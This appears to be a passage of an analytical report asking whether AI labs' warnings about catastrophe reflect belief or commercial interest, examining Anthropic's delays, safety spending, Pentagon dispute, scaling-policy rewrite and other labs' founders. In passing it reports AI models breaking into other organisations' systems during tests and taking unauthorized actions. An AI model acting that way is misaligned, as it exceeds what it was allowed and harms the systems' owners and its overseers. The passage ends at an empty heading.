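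A costly signal of belief is an action that would be too expensive for someone who didn't hold the belief. Suppose that delaying a model costs a lab $500 million in sales and earns it good publicity worth $200 million. A lab that expects an early release to do $1 billion of harm, and cares about that harm, will delay, while a lab that sees no danger will not. But if the publicity is worth $600 million, both labs will delay, and an observer can't tell from the delay what either believes.

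Most risk claims are what economists call cheap talk, meaning that the speaker loses nothing by making them, whether they are true or false. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that listeners can still learn something from cheap talk if their interests overlap with the speaker's. As those interests diverge, listeners can trust only vaguer messages, and eventually they can learn nothing. A lab that shares the public's wish to avoid a catastrophe might therefore be credible when it says that the danger is serious, but much less so when it puts the risk at 10 percent rather than 15. Claims in a prospectus aren't cheap talk, because investors can sue if they are false.

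### Toner's report and the first Claude

In October 2023 Helen Toner, who was then on OpenAI's board, and her co-authors Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels applied this idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions*. They wrote it for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and were mainly concerned with how governments and companies can avoid misreading one another. They distinguished four ways of making a signal costly, which also appear in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a political-science paper on credibility:

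- A company ties its hands when it makes a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break.
- It sinks costs when it pays at the outset, for example by building test facilities.
- It pays in instalments when it takes on a lasting burden, such as continued inspection.
- Its costs are reducible when it pays up front but can earn the money back, for example by making models that are easier to understand.

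Toner and her co-authors compared OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 with Anthropic's decision to delay its chatbot, Claude. Anthropic had a version of Claude in 2022 but didn't release it to the public until March 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT. Toner and her co-authors read the delay as a costly signal of restraint, because Anthropic gave up the chance to be first in order to avoid setting off a race. They thought the system card had done less for OpenAI's reputation, because the rush that followed ChatGPT had drawn attention away from it. Altman was angry about the comparison and tried to remove Toner from OpenAI's board, weeks before the board briefly dismissed him.

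The delay is good evidence that Anthropic's founders were willing to give up something for safety, but it probably doesn't show that they were willing to give up as much as they turned out to lose. An action reveals a belief only to the extent that the person expected to lose something by it. ChatGPT became the best-known AI product in the world, so the delay looks very expensive with hindsight, but in 2022 hardly anyone expected a chatbot to be so popular.

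Proving good intentions is also harder than proving that a threat is sincere. A country that threatens war and means it may never have to fight, because the threat works. A company that wants to show it is careful usually has to give something up even if it is honest, and in a race it falls behind competitors who may be less careful.

### Spending on safety

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic had always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks and had tried to put "prudence over profit". The company reported that safety research used 6 percent of its research computing during one week in July. That is a modest share, although safety research may need more people and less computing than other research.

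Anthropic does some of the safety work it promises. In October 2026 it finished an automated system for finding ways around its models' filters against chemical and biological weapons, almost three months ahead of its target date, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). It had said in February that it was only moderately confident of succeeding. But Anthropic sets these goals itself and judges whether it has met them.

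The filters can cost Anthropic business because they can turn away legitimate biologists. In a reply to a critic that Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei lists them among choices that were "very costly to us commercially". Yet in February, Anthropic had written that it put this level of safeguards in place "at reasonable costs". Customers also pay for models that follow instructions and don't embarrass them, so Anthropic probably earns back some of what it spends. Much of this cost is what *Decoding Intentions* calls reducible.

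The company made a more visible sacrifice in the summer, after its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy teams and could not return until their new team had met set criteria, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026). If each engineer costs $1 million a year, two months of their time costs $25 million. The delays to new features and models, which affected investors and waiting customers, probably cost much more.

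But a lab that didn't care about catastrophe would probably have done the same. Few businesses want to buy software from a company whose models break into other people's computers. OpenAI had also paused some training after similar incidents, so the pause doesn't distinguish the lab with the stronger reputation for safety from its main competitor.

### Was it costly to withhold Mythos?

Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 but still published a 244-page system card for the model. Altman dismissed the decision to withhold it as marketing. *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, says the company wanted its selected partners to prepare their defences before less responsible developers had anything similar.

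Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, thought withholding the model was very costly for Anthropic. The company's annualised revenue (what it would earn in a year at its current pace) had just risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in about three months. He argued that a general release would probably push that figure into the hundreds of billions, and that Anthropic had decided the money wasn't worth the risk. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that Wiblin hadn't explained where this estimate came from or considered that Anthropic might have been building excitement, ahead of its share sale, about a model that wasn't ready. A commenter defended Wiblin's side, pointing out that companies rarely market software to other businesses by calling it extremely dangerous and listing their own mistakes.

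Wiblin's estimate is hard to believe. Even $200 billion would have been more than six times what Anthropic was earning, and Anthropic would have needed enough computers to serve all those customers. A more cautious estimate might assume that a general release would have raised revenue by a fifth, which is an extra $500 million a month on annual revenue of $30 billion. If Anthropic's computers were already fully occupied, it would have lost far less, because new customers would have displaced existing ones.

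The forum writer's alternative also lacks evidence. Selected partners were already using the model, so it can't have been far from ready, though serving a few partners is easier than serving the public. By November Anthropic had released a later model in the same series, Claude Mythos 5.2, so it had postponed part of the income rather than given it up. The delay hurt investors and organisations outside the chosen group, which could have used the model to find flaws in their own systems.

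The decision had a real cost for Anthropic, but the size of that cost is unknown, as is the amount of publicity Anthropic got in return. The decision is some evidence that Anthropic believed its warning about hacking, and much weaker evidence that it believed its warnings about extinction.

### A delay that outsiders can't see

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He said that no security incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". The company would also wait 14 days before using each new model that advances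 the frontier in research to make future models more capable. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) raises the problem of "fakeability", or how easily a company can send a signal without doing what the signal implies. A training delay is easy to fake because outsiders don't know when Anthropic would otherwise have started, and projects of this size often run late. The independent evaluators who now have employee-like access to the company could check whether a delay was deliberate, which would make the company's claim much more useful as evidence.

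The delay also had a business purpose. It was partly meant to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), since a competitor who stole them would get the product for almost nothing. But the timing is evidence against the idea that Anthropic announced the delay to sell shares, because investors had already bought them.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is the hardest of these actions to explain as marketing. The company signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It later sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In February 2026, after the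 talks failed, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the government designated it a "supply chain risk". Amodei refused to back down, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

The government used two legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August a federal judge in California rejected one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to keep the model from doing national-security work. The decision let the Pentagon keep removing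 Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it for Pentagon work. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

The contract was worth less than 1 percent of the $30 billion a year that Anthropic was earning by April. The designation put much more revenue at risk, because many large companies do some work for the Pentagon and might find it simpler to avoid Claude. Anthropic's investors and staff bore this risk, and military users lost a tool. The company may have won some goodwill from customers and recruits who disliked the Pentagon's terms, but it could hardly have counted on enough to make fighting its own government profitable.

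Amodei may not have expected such a harsh response when the talks began, but he kept to his position after the designation, when he knew much more about the consequences. An executive who only wanted to look principled would have had good reason to settle then.

The refusal is strong evidence that Amodei believes governments could misuse AI, and it fits his 2017 email against auctioning AGI among governments. But it is weak evidence that he thinks Claude's successors could escape control and kill everyone, since someone who dismissed that idea could still object to mass surveillance.

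### A promise to pause

In February 2026, the same month as the break with the Pentagon, Anthropic gave up the commitment that critics had most often cited as proof of its seriousness. When it published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, Anthropic wrote that its safety levels "implicitly" required it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. In May 2025 the introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced this commitment with two lists, one of things the company planned to do itself and one of things it thought the whole industry should do. The company wrote there that it "cannot commit" to following the industry list unilaterally.

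| Version | What Anthropic would do if its safeguards fell behind | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training of more powerful models | First version |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Not train or deploy models without adequate safeguards | Full tests every six months instead of three; a new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Same as 2.0 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
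| 3.0, February 2026 | Delay its most capable models only if it has a clear lead, or if all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards | Risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

The May 2025 change was small, but the timing looks bad. Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month that it put its ASL-3 safeguards into effect and had to meet that standard. Nine months later, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its higher safety levels were still "largely undefined".

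Anthropic gave three reasons for the 2026 rewrite. First, tests could no longer show clearly whether a model was dangerous. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this wasn't enough to show that the risk was high. Second, governments had become less willing to regulate. Third, no company could meet the strictest requirements alone, since outside security experts thought that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

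These are serious reasons, and revising openly is better than pretending to comply. But the new conditions for delay rarely apply in a close race. Anthropic must delay if it is clearly ahead, or if all its competitors at the same level are demonstrably careful. If the leading companies are only a few months apart, as Amodei says, and one of them is careless, neither condition is met and Anthropic no longer has to delay. In April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, and the delay in November suggests that it sometimes will.

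People disagree about whether this broke a promise. The employee who led the rewrite points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always said it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The employee also concedes that people could easily have thought the company had committed to pausing, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". A critic replied under the copy on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic's staff had never told him the commitment depended on what other companies did. Williams and Freund also describe the old policy as a commitment to pause in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word.

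The wording of the old policy probably allowed the change. But Anthropic knew it had gained trust because people thought the commitment was stronger than that. A company's promise to limit its own actions is good evidence that it is serious only if breaking the promise would hurt it, and Anthropic's record share sale came only nine months after it broke this one. This is relevant to how much to trust a lab's next voluntary commitment.

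The change soon mattered, because on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met one of the policy's thresholds, for AI that doubles the pace at which AI itself improves. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic said it didn't think that model had reached the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the one in the system card was about only one model. The 2025 policy had a similar threshold and required Anthropic to have stronger safeguards in place before training or deploying a model that crossed it.

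### Building what it warns about

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin of Encode listed nine things Anthropic had done that seemed at odds with its call to slow down. They included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on automating AI research, the rewrite of the scaling policy and the draft bill. Anthropic had also told Congress in a letter that its models' break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of a test, not as evidence of bad goals. It later backed away from the letter.

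Amodei answered that the computing deals and research spending were ordinary business that predated his call for a slower pace. He conceded that the company could have handled the letter and the bill better, but defended the policy changes as necessary flexibility. He also gave his own list of costly choices, including the delay of Mythos, the clash with the Pentagon, support for California's SB 53 and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these came at substantial cost, but thinks that in several cases other considerations left Anthropic little choice, including some that the public can't see.

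It is odd to call Anthropic's spending on AI research ordinary business, because ordinary companies don't say that their main line of research could end in human extinction. Anthropic's warning is why people ask about its spending on that research.

The joint statement now known as *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published the day before the share sale, makes the accusation more bluntly. It says that Anthropic uses "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". The charge about branding is fair, since the founders told investors that the market would reward safety, but it doesn't show that the company's concern for safety is insincere. "Quietly" is an unfair description of the 2026 rewrite, which Anthropic announced and explained at length, though it fits the change about insiders better.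 The draft bill supports the complaint about lobbying.

The signatories agree about Anthropic but disagree about AI more broadly. Steven Pinker, a psychologist, has long argued that people exaggerate the danger of AI. Guillaume Verdon leads a movement that wants technology to advance faster. They signed alongside Nate Soares, who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and the leaders of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful models. Some signatories also have their own business interests. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company.

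All of them can see a gap between what Anthropic says and what it does, but they disagree about which should change. Soares takes the warnings seriously and wants the company to stop building. Someone who shares Pinker's view would conclude that the warnings are wrong and that the company can keep building. The length and variety of the list therefore support the charge of inconsistency, but they don't show whether Anthropic exaggerates the danger or is reckless about a real one.

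### The case for a careful lab at the frontier

Anthropic's founders deny that their actions contradict their warnings. They argue that other companies will build powerful AI whether or not Anthropic does, so the world is safer with a careful company among the leaders. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he hopes to show that responsible methods are practical and to press competitors to copy them, rather than to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

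He says that when recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done this, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. There is some outside evidence of this kind of influence. Within months of Anthropic's first scaling policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar ones, and California, New York and the EU later required developers to publish such frameworks.

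The same influence can also discourage other labs from making safety commitments and push them to move faster. After Anthropic weakened its policy, Mowshowitz asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't keep. Amodei also admits that being ahead "accelerates the field".

A small change in the estimates can reverse the argument's conclusion. Suppose, using invented numbers, that careless companies alone would bring a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. A careful lab at the frontier lowers this by 5 percentage points by setting an example, but raises it by 3 points because everyone hurries to keep up, so it reduces the risk by 2 points overall. If the hurry adds 7 points instead, the lab increases the risk by 2 points. Nobody can measure either effect that precisely, so founders who want to build AI can easily persuade themselves that their lab reduces the risk.

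This is why critics say the argument can justify almost any commercial choice. Revenue pays for the computing power that keeps a lab at the frontier, and being at the frontier gives it influence over safety. On this reasoning, a bigger data centre, an earlier release or a weaker promise can all count as safety measures. Amodei writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". But he doesn't name any evidence that would convince him, and without that the promise isn't credible.

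The argument also doesn't show that Anthropic has to lead. Anthropic has said that "you can't do safety from second place", yet Amodei says in his November essay that his strategy still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in front. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic runs two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety practices, and draws its competitors into both. He considers this a poor trade because he finds even Anthropic's safety practices "woefully inadequate".

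### Insincerity, pressure or a gamble

Conduct that doesn't match a warning can have at least three explanations. The speaker may not believe the warning. They may believe it but feel unable to act on it while competitors keep building AI. Or they may believe it and have decided that building AI is probably the best option available.

A lab that didn't believe its warnings would take only the precautions that benefited its business. Commercial self-interest could explain most of Anthropic's safety spending and perhaps the delay of Mythos, but not the fight with the Pentagon. Insincerity therefore doesn't explain everything the company does, though its leaders could be sincere about surveillance and still overstate other dangers.

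Competitive pressure explains the rewritten policy well, and Anthropic itself gives that explanation. In June 2026 the company argued that one lab pausing alone would only change who leads (Quartz, 2026). It said any real slowdown would need several leading labs in different countries to stop on the same terms and check on one another. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who later signed the MisAnthropic Statement, doubted that the company meant it. "I think he wants to keep going full speed ahead," he said of Amodei in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

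A considered gamble would look much the same from outside, because a lab that thinks it should be at the frontier will also refuse to fall behind. The difference should appear when a lab has the chance to slow all the labs down at once. A lab that races only because of its competitors should welcome strict rules that bind them all, while one that wants to lead for its own sake should prefer rules that leave it free to stay ahead.

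Anthropic's lobbying is partly consistent with its warnings. The bill it circulated in October would have placed few legal constraints on the company. Six weeks later, Amodei called for compulsory audits, a legal limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and letting states set stricter rules in most areas. If the company's lobbyists now press Congress for those rules as hard as they pressed for the October bill, competitive pressure will become a much more convincing explanation of why it races.

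## Do founders' beliefs explain what labs say better than commercial interest does?

Anthropic's record alone can't show whether conviction or commercial interest produces its warnings, because its founders have had both motives from the start. If selling frontier models were enough to make a company warn about them, other labs would give warnings much like Anthropic's, whereas if founders' beliefs drive the warnings, they should differ between labs as those beliefs do.

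### Eight labs and their founders

In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) reports that four lab leaders endorsed a slower pace of AI development within a nine-hour period on 12 September 2026. Amodei did so in an essay published that morning. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed towards the right path.

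Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Meta, had argued the opposite a month earlier in *The Future is for Everyone*. He found it surprising that so many people developing AI talk of doom, and asked why anyone who expected doom would rush to build AI. He thinks the real danger is that fear will persuade people to let a few institutions control the technology.

| Lab | A founder's earlier view | A leader's recent statement | Business and model weights |
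|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei, 2016: lead author of a paper on AI accidents | Amodei, September 2026: labs must slow down, or AI agents could take over the internet | Mostly business customers; closed |
| OpenAI | Altman, 2015: superhuman AI is probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence | Altman, September 2026: "we need to pace the frontier" | Consumers and businesses; best models closed, some others open |
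| Google DeepMind | Shane Legg, 2011: AI is his "number 1 risk for this century" | Hassabis, September 2026: Amodei's direction is correct | Part of Alphabet; best models closed, some smaller ones open |
| Safe Superintelligence | Sutskever, 2023: superintelligence could lead to human extinction | Sutskever, November 2025: labs will become far more "paranoid" about safety as AI grows powerful | Launched without a product; closed |
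| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Musk, 2014: AI may be our biggest existential threat | Musk, September 2026: "Dario is right" | Part of SpaceX; some older models open |
| Meta | Zuckerberg, 2017: doomsday talk is irresponsible | Zuckerberg, August 2026: the talk is "so filled with doom" | Advertising; many models open, recently more selective |
| Mistral | Mensch, 2024: likened talk of AGI to religion | Mensch, June 2025: the bigger risk is that people lose skills by relying on AI | Businesses and governments; many models open |
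| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun, 2019: co-wrote an article telling readers not to fear a robot takeover | LeCun, November 2025: people are "scaring everyone with dubious studies" | New research company; LeCun favours open models |

LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist for years. He made the remark in the second-to-last column shortly before he confirmed that he was leaving to start AMI Labs.

What the labs say about danger differs in line with their founders' beliefs. Five labs had a founder who feared AI early, and their leaders still say it is dangerous, though Sutskever's recent statement is more a prediction about other companies than a warning. The other three had founders who dismissed the fear and still do, but Zuckerberg makes some concessions. He writes that people should take the challenges of superintelligence "very seriously", and 新智元's *小扎炮轰AI末日论！超级智能要人人可用，少数人控制才危险* (2026) notes that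 in July 2025 he promised to be careful about which abilities Meta made freely available.

Eight labs are too few for any statistical conclusion, and their founders may have picked up their views from one another. The founders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Safe Superintelligence and xAI were all involved in OpenAI, and LeCun and two of Mistral's three founders came from Meta. If we treat the labs as eight separate cases, five warnings and three dismissals assigned at random would match the founders' earlier views only once in 56 tries. If we count only three groups, built around OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta, a perfect match would happen by chance one time in three.

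### What other large companies admit

The claim that selling AI is enough to produce warnings can be tested on a larger sample. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) checked 539 annual reports and other public documents from 200 companies against a list of 24 AI risks. The sample included the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. A company got credit for a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response.

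Of the 100 largest companies, 32 percent acknowledged no AI risk. For the 1,000 largest, the estimate is 62 percent, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Thirteen of the top 100, including Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba, build general-purpose AI. Eleven of them acknowledged that AI might discriminate against people, but only two acknowledged that it might act against human goals. None of the top 100 acknowledged that AI could concentrate power in a few hands, the danger Zuckerberg now stresses most.

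So building general-purpose AI doesn't by itself make a company warn about losing control of it. If such warnings were good advertising for any company selling a model, more than two of the 13 should have issued them. But the companies may have had little reason to advertise in these documents, and executives sometimes say things their annual reports leave out. Saeri and colleagues also collected the documents in January and February 2026, before that summer's break-ins by AI models. Their sample excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, which weren't publicly traded then.

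Large companies like Alphabet also have other products to protect. A search engine's advertisers gain nothing from hearing that AI might escape control, while a company that sells only AI may want investors to think that AI matters more than anything else. The large companies' silence is therefore evidence against a general commercial motive for warning, but not against a commercial motive specific to specialised labs.

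### Customers, open weights and the race

Commercial interest could also explain the differences between the eight labs, because they don't all make money in the same way. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, some of which will pay for a supplier with a reputation for caution. Meta makes most of its money from advertising, so it has less to gain from such a reputation.

Mistral is a problem for this explanation because it sells to banks and governments, which are among the most cautious customers, yet Mensch plays down catastrophe. He may have found that cautious European customers worry more about depending on American companies than about extinction. Or his interest in open models may outweigh his interest in seeming careful.

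A company that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, and anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards. If governments came to believe that powerful models could help people make biological weapons, they might ban such releases, which would hurt Meta and Mistral far more than Anthropic. Companies that release weights therefore have a good commercial reason to deny that the danger is serious. Labs that keep their models closed have a commercial reason to stress it, since a ban would remove free competitors.

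Among these eight labs, how open a lab is with its models predicts its warnings almost as well as its founders' beliefs do. To separate the two explanations, we would need a lab whose founders fear AI but give their models away, or one whose founders are relaxed about AI but keep their models closed. OpenAI came close to the first case in its early years. In 2015, Altman publicly called AI a threat to humanity's existence and co-founded the lab, which promised to share its research widely.

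Meta has recently moved towards the second case. It spent years promoting open models, but *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026) reports that it has changed course over the past year or so, after its Llama models underwhelmed Silicon Valley. Zuckerberg still objects to talk of doom. Both cases are only weak evidence that beliefs matter apart from openness, because OpenAI had no sales to protect in 2015 and Zuckerberg still says wide access is key to AI's future.

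Beliefs may also influence the business model. A founder who thinks AI could kill millions will probably keep the model weights secret, which a founder who thinks this is a fantasy will see little reason to do. If so, openness is partly an effect of the founder's beliefs, and comparing only labs with the same policy on openness would hide some of the effect of those beliefs on what labs say.

Commercial interest doesn't explain much about why a lab would call for a pause, because a pause can help a company whether it is ahead or behind. Critics suspect that the leading labs want a slowdown to protect their lead, which would keep Meta and Mistral, which are behind, from catching up. But Musk had no model when he signed the 2023 letter calling for a moratorium, in the same month that he incorporated xAI.

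### Why four labs agreed in September

Berkowitz suggests a political motive for the agreement on 12 September. The midterm elections were 51 days away, data centres were unpopular, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced AI. Putting safety ahead of growth may have been the labs' only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. David Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, this was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick.

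Political pressure explains the timing of the four leaders' statements better than their beliefs do, since they had held those beliefs for a decade or more. It explains less well which leaders spoke. Meta faced the same election and builds some of the same unpopular data centres, but Zuckerberg had responded to the public mood by attacking the warnings. The four who endorsed a slowdown all led labs with a founder who had already said publicly that they feared AI.

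Altman also gave up a public share sale, at least for a while. In an interview released the same day, he said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. He may have had other reasons for waiting, such as doubts about the price. But Anthropic went ahead with its share sale two months later, so the two labs gave nearly the same warning but made opposite decisions about selling shares.

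### Before there was anything to sell

Statements that founders made before they had a product are useful because they couldn't have been advertising one. Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He was addressing the public, not a potential donor, three months before he emailed Musk about building a lab. Legg gave his view in 2011, less than a year after he co-founded DeepMind.

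The founders may still have had a commercial reason to talk about danger. A new lab without a product has to raise money from people who believe in its mission, and some of those most willing to fund AI research in those years were afraid of AI. Jaan Tallinn, for example, invested early in DeepMind and later in Anthropic. Warnings about AI may help a lab most with its first investors, and less once it needs money from ordinary ones.

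The sceptics' early statements have the same weakness. Zuckerberg was dismissing the danger years before Meta released its first Llama model in 2023, so he didn't adopt the view to defend open weights. But he already had a commercial reason to play down the danger in 2014. Cade Metz writes in *Genius Makers* that Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner that year hoping to get him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm with their sudden push into AI.

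### Do warnings rise when a lab raises money?

In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic both toned down their warnings when they needed investors' money, the opposite of what we would expect if fear attracted investors. Altman had already softened by November 2023, when he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct. In September 2024 he published "The Intelligence Age", an essay about coming prosperity in which he named only one specific harm, disruption to jobs. Nine days later OpenAI announced that it had raised $6.6 billion.

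Amodei published his own optimistic essay, the roughly 14,000-word "Machines of Loving Grace", that October, while Anthropic was looking for money. He described how AI might squeeze 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five or ten, and reduce poverty and mental illness. Amazon invested another $4 billion in Anthropic the following month.

Amodei also explained in the essay why he usually talked about risks. He saw them as the main thing standing between humanity and a very good future, and he worried that AI companies praising their own technology would sound like propagandists. He wanted to correct the impression that he was a "doomer". His explanation is plausible, though a cynic could say he had noticed that investors prefer hope. Investors could have been satisfied with much less than a long essay on neuroscience and economic development, so he probably didn't write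 it only for them.

The pattern changed in 2026, when Anthropic's leaders gave some of their gravest warnings in the weeks before its share sale. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that many people took Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction for either a disastrous gaffe or calculated "fear marketing", ahead of a sale that could value the company at $2 trillion. The company went public at about $1.5 trillion. That gives no support to the idea that fear raised the price, though it doesn't show that fear lowered it either, because many other things affect a company's value.

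The timing test is weak in any case, because Anthropic has raised money so often that almost anything its leaders say falls within a few months of a funding round. A better test would count all their public statements over several years and compare the months before each round with the months after it. Nobody seems to have done this, and two essays and one share sale are too little evidence to substitute for it.

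Altman's record is hard to explain by belief alone. He called AI the greatest threat to humanity in 2015, expected a bright future in 2023 and 2024, and wanted to slow the frontier in 2026. He may have changed his mind twice as the evidence changed, and the break-ins of summer 2026 gave him a reason to. But his tone also followed what investors and politicians wanted to hear. Founders' beliefs seem to explain the differences between labs better than commercial interest does, while outside pressure explains much of why a founder sounds more worried in some years than in others.

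### The employees' appeal

Lab employees have different stakes from their bosses. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 of them published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing such work.

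The appeal was milder than some of the coverage suggested. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, stresses that the appeal didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories and said "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option of a pause, which someone could support while thinking extinction very unlikely.

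The number of signatures rose from 1,134 on the first day to more than 1,200 on the next, and later passed 1,300. Nobody has published how many people could have signed, or how many signed from each company. One version of the page listed 1,171 signatures, which would be about 12 percent of those eligible if 10,000 people could have signed, but about 2 percent if 50,000 could have. Staff who didn't sign may have disagreed or may not have seen the appeal, so we can't infer what the average employee thinks from the signatures.

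Signing was also much easier for some employees than for others. Amodei and several of his co-founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies officially endorsed the appeal. A junior researcher at Anthropic who signed was agreeing with the boss, whereas Meta employees who signed were disagreeing with Zuckerberg. 虎嗅's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reports that he came out against the thinking behind the appeal on the same day. Yet Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed, as did Summer Yue, its director of alignment and risk, and Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research.

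This split inside Meta is some of the best evidence that a company's commercial interest doesn't determine what its people say. Zhao and Zuckerberg had the same business model and customers, and both gain if Meta does well. Zhao wrote that AI was progressing at a rate society "might not be ready for" and would bring "unprecedented social and safety risks". He had joined Meta from OpenAI a year earlier and may have brought his views from there, as Anthropic's early staff did. But his interests weren't identical to Zuckerberg's, because a scientist of his standing could easily find another job, and he may care more about what other researchers think of him.

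### People who left, and people who never joined

Employees who resign over safety usually give up money or influence. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) counts Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable warning of its kind since 2023. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely, and has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent. Jan Leike left OpenAI a year later, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril".

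Some researchers who left AI companies kept a stake in the industry. Leike moved to Anthropic, where he still works, so his criticism of OpenAI also suited his next employer. Hinton is a better witness because he retired from Google at 75 and joined no competitor.

Coxon's post reached about a hundred times as many people as Sharma's, but that doesn't make Coxon more credible. Lichtenberg points to research by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. True warnings can spread this way as easily as false ones, but a cascade does make warnings from before September 2026 more useful as independent evidence than the many that followed.

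Bengio, a professor in Montreal, has never worked for a frontier lab and gains nothing when Anthropic sells a subscription. He does have ties to people in this story, since donors including Tallinn and Open Philanthropy funded LawZero, the nonprofit he started in 2025 to work on safer AI. But he had already been warning about AI for two years, so their money can't explain why he began.

Bengio, Hinton and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour. They know the same science, but LeCun thinks the other two are wrong about the dangers of AI. Although he worked for Meta for most of the years he said so, he was also a professor at New York University and kept his opinion when he left Meta. Experts evidently reach both conclusions about the dangers without a lab's sales to influence them, so commercial interest isn't needed to explain why a founder believes either one.

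### What surveys can and can't compare

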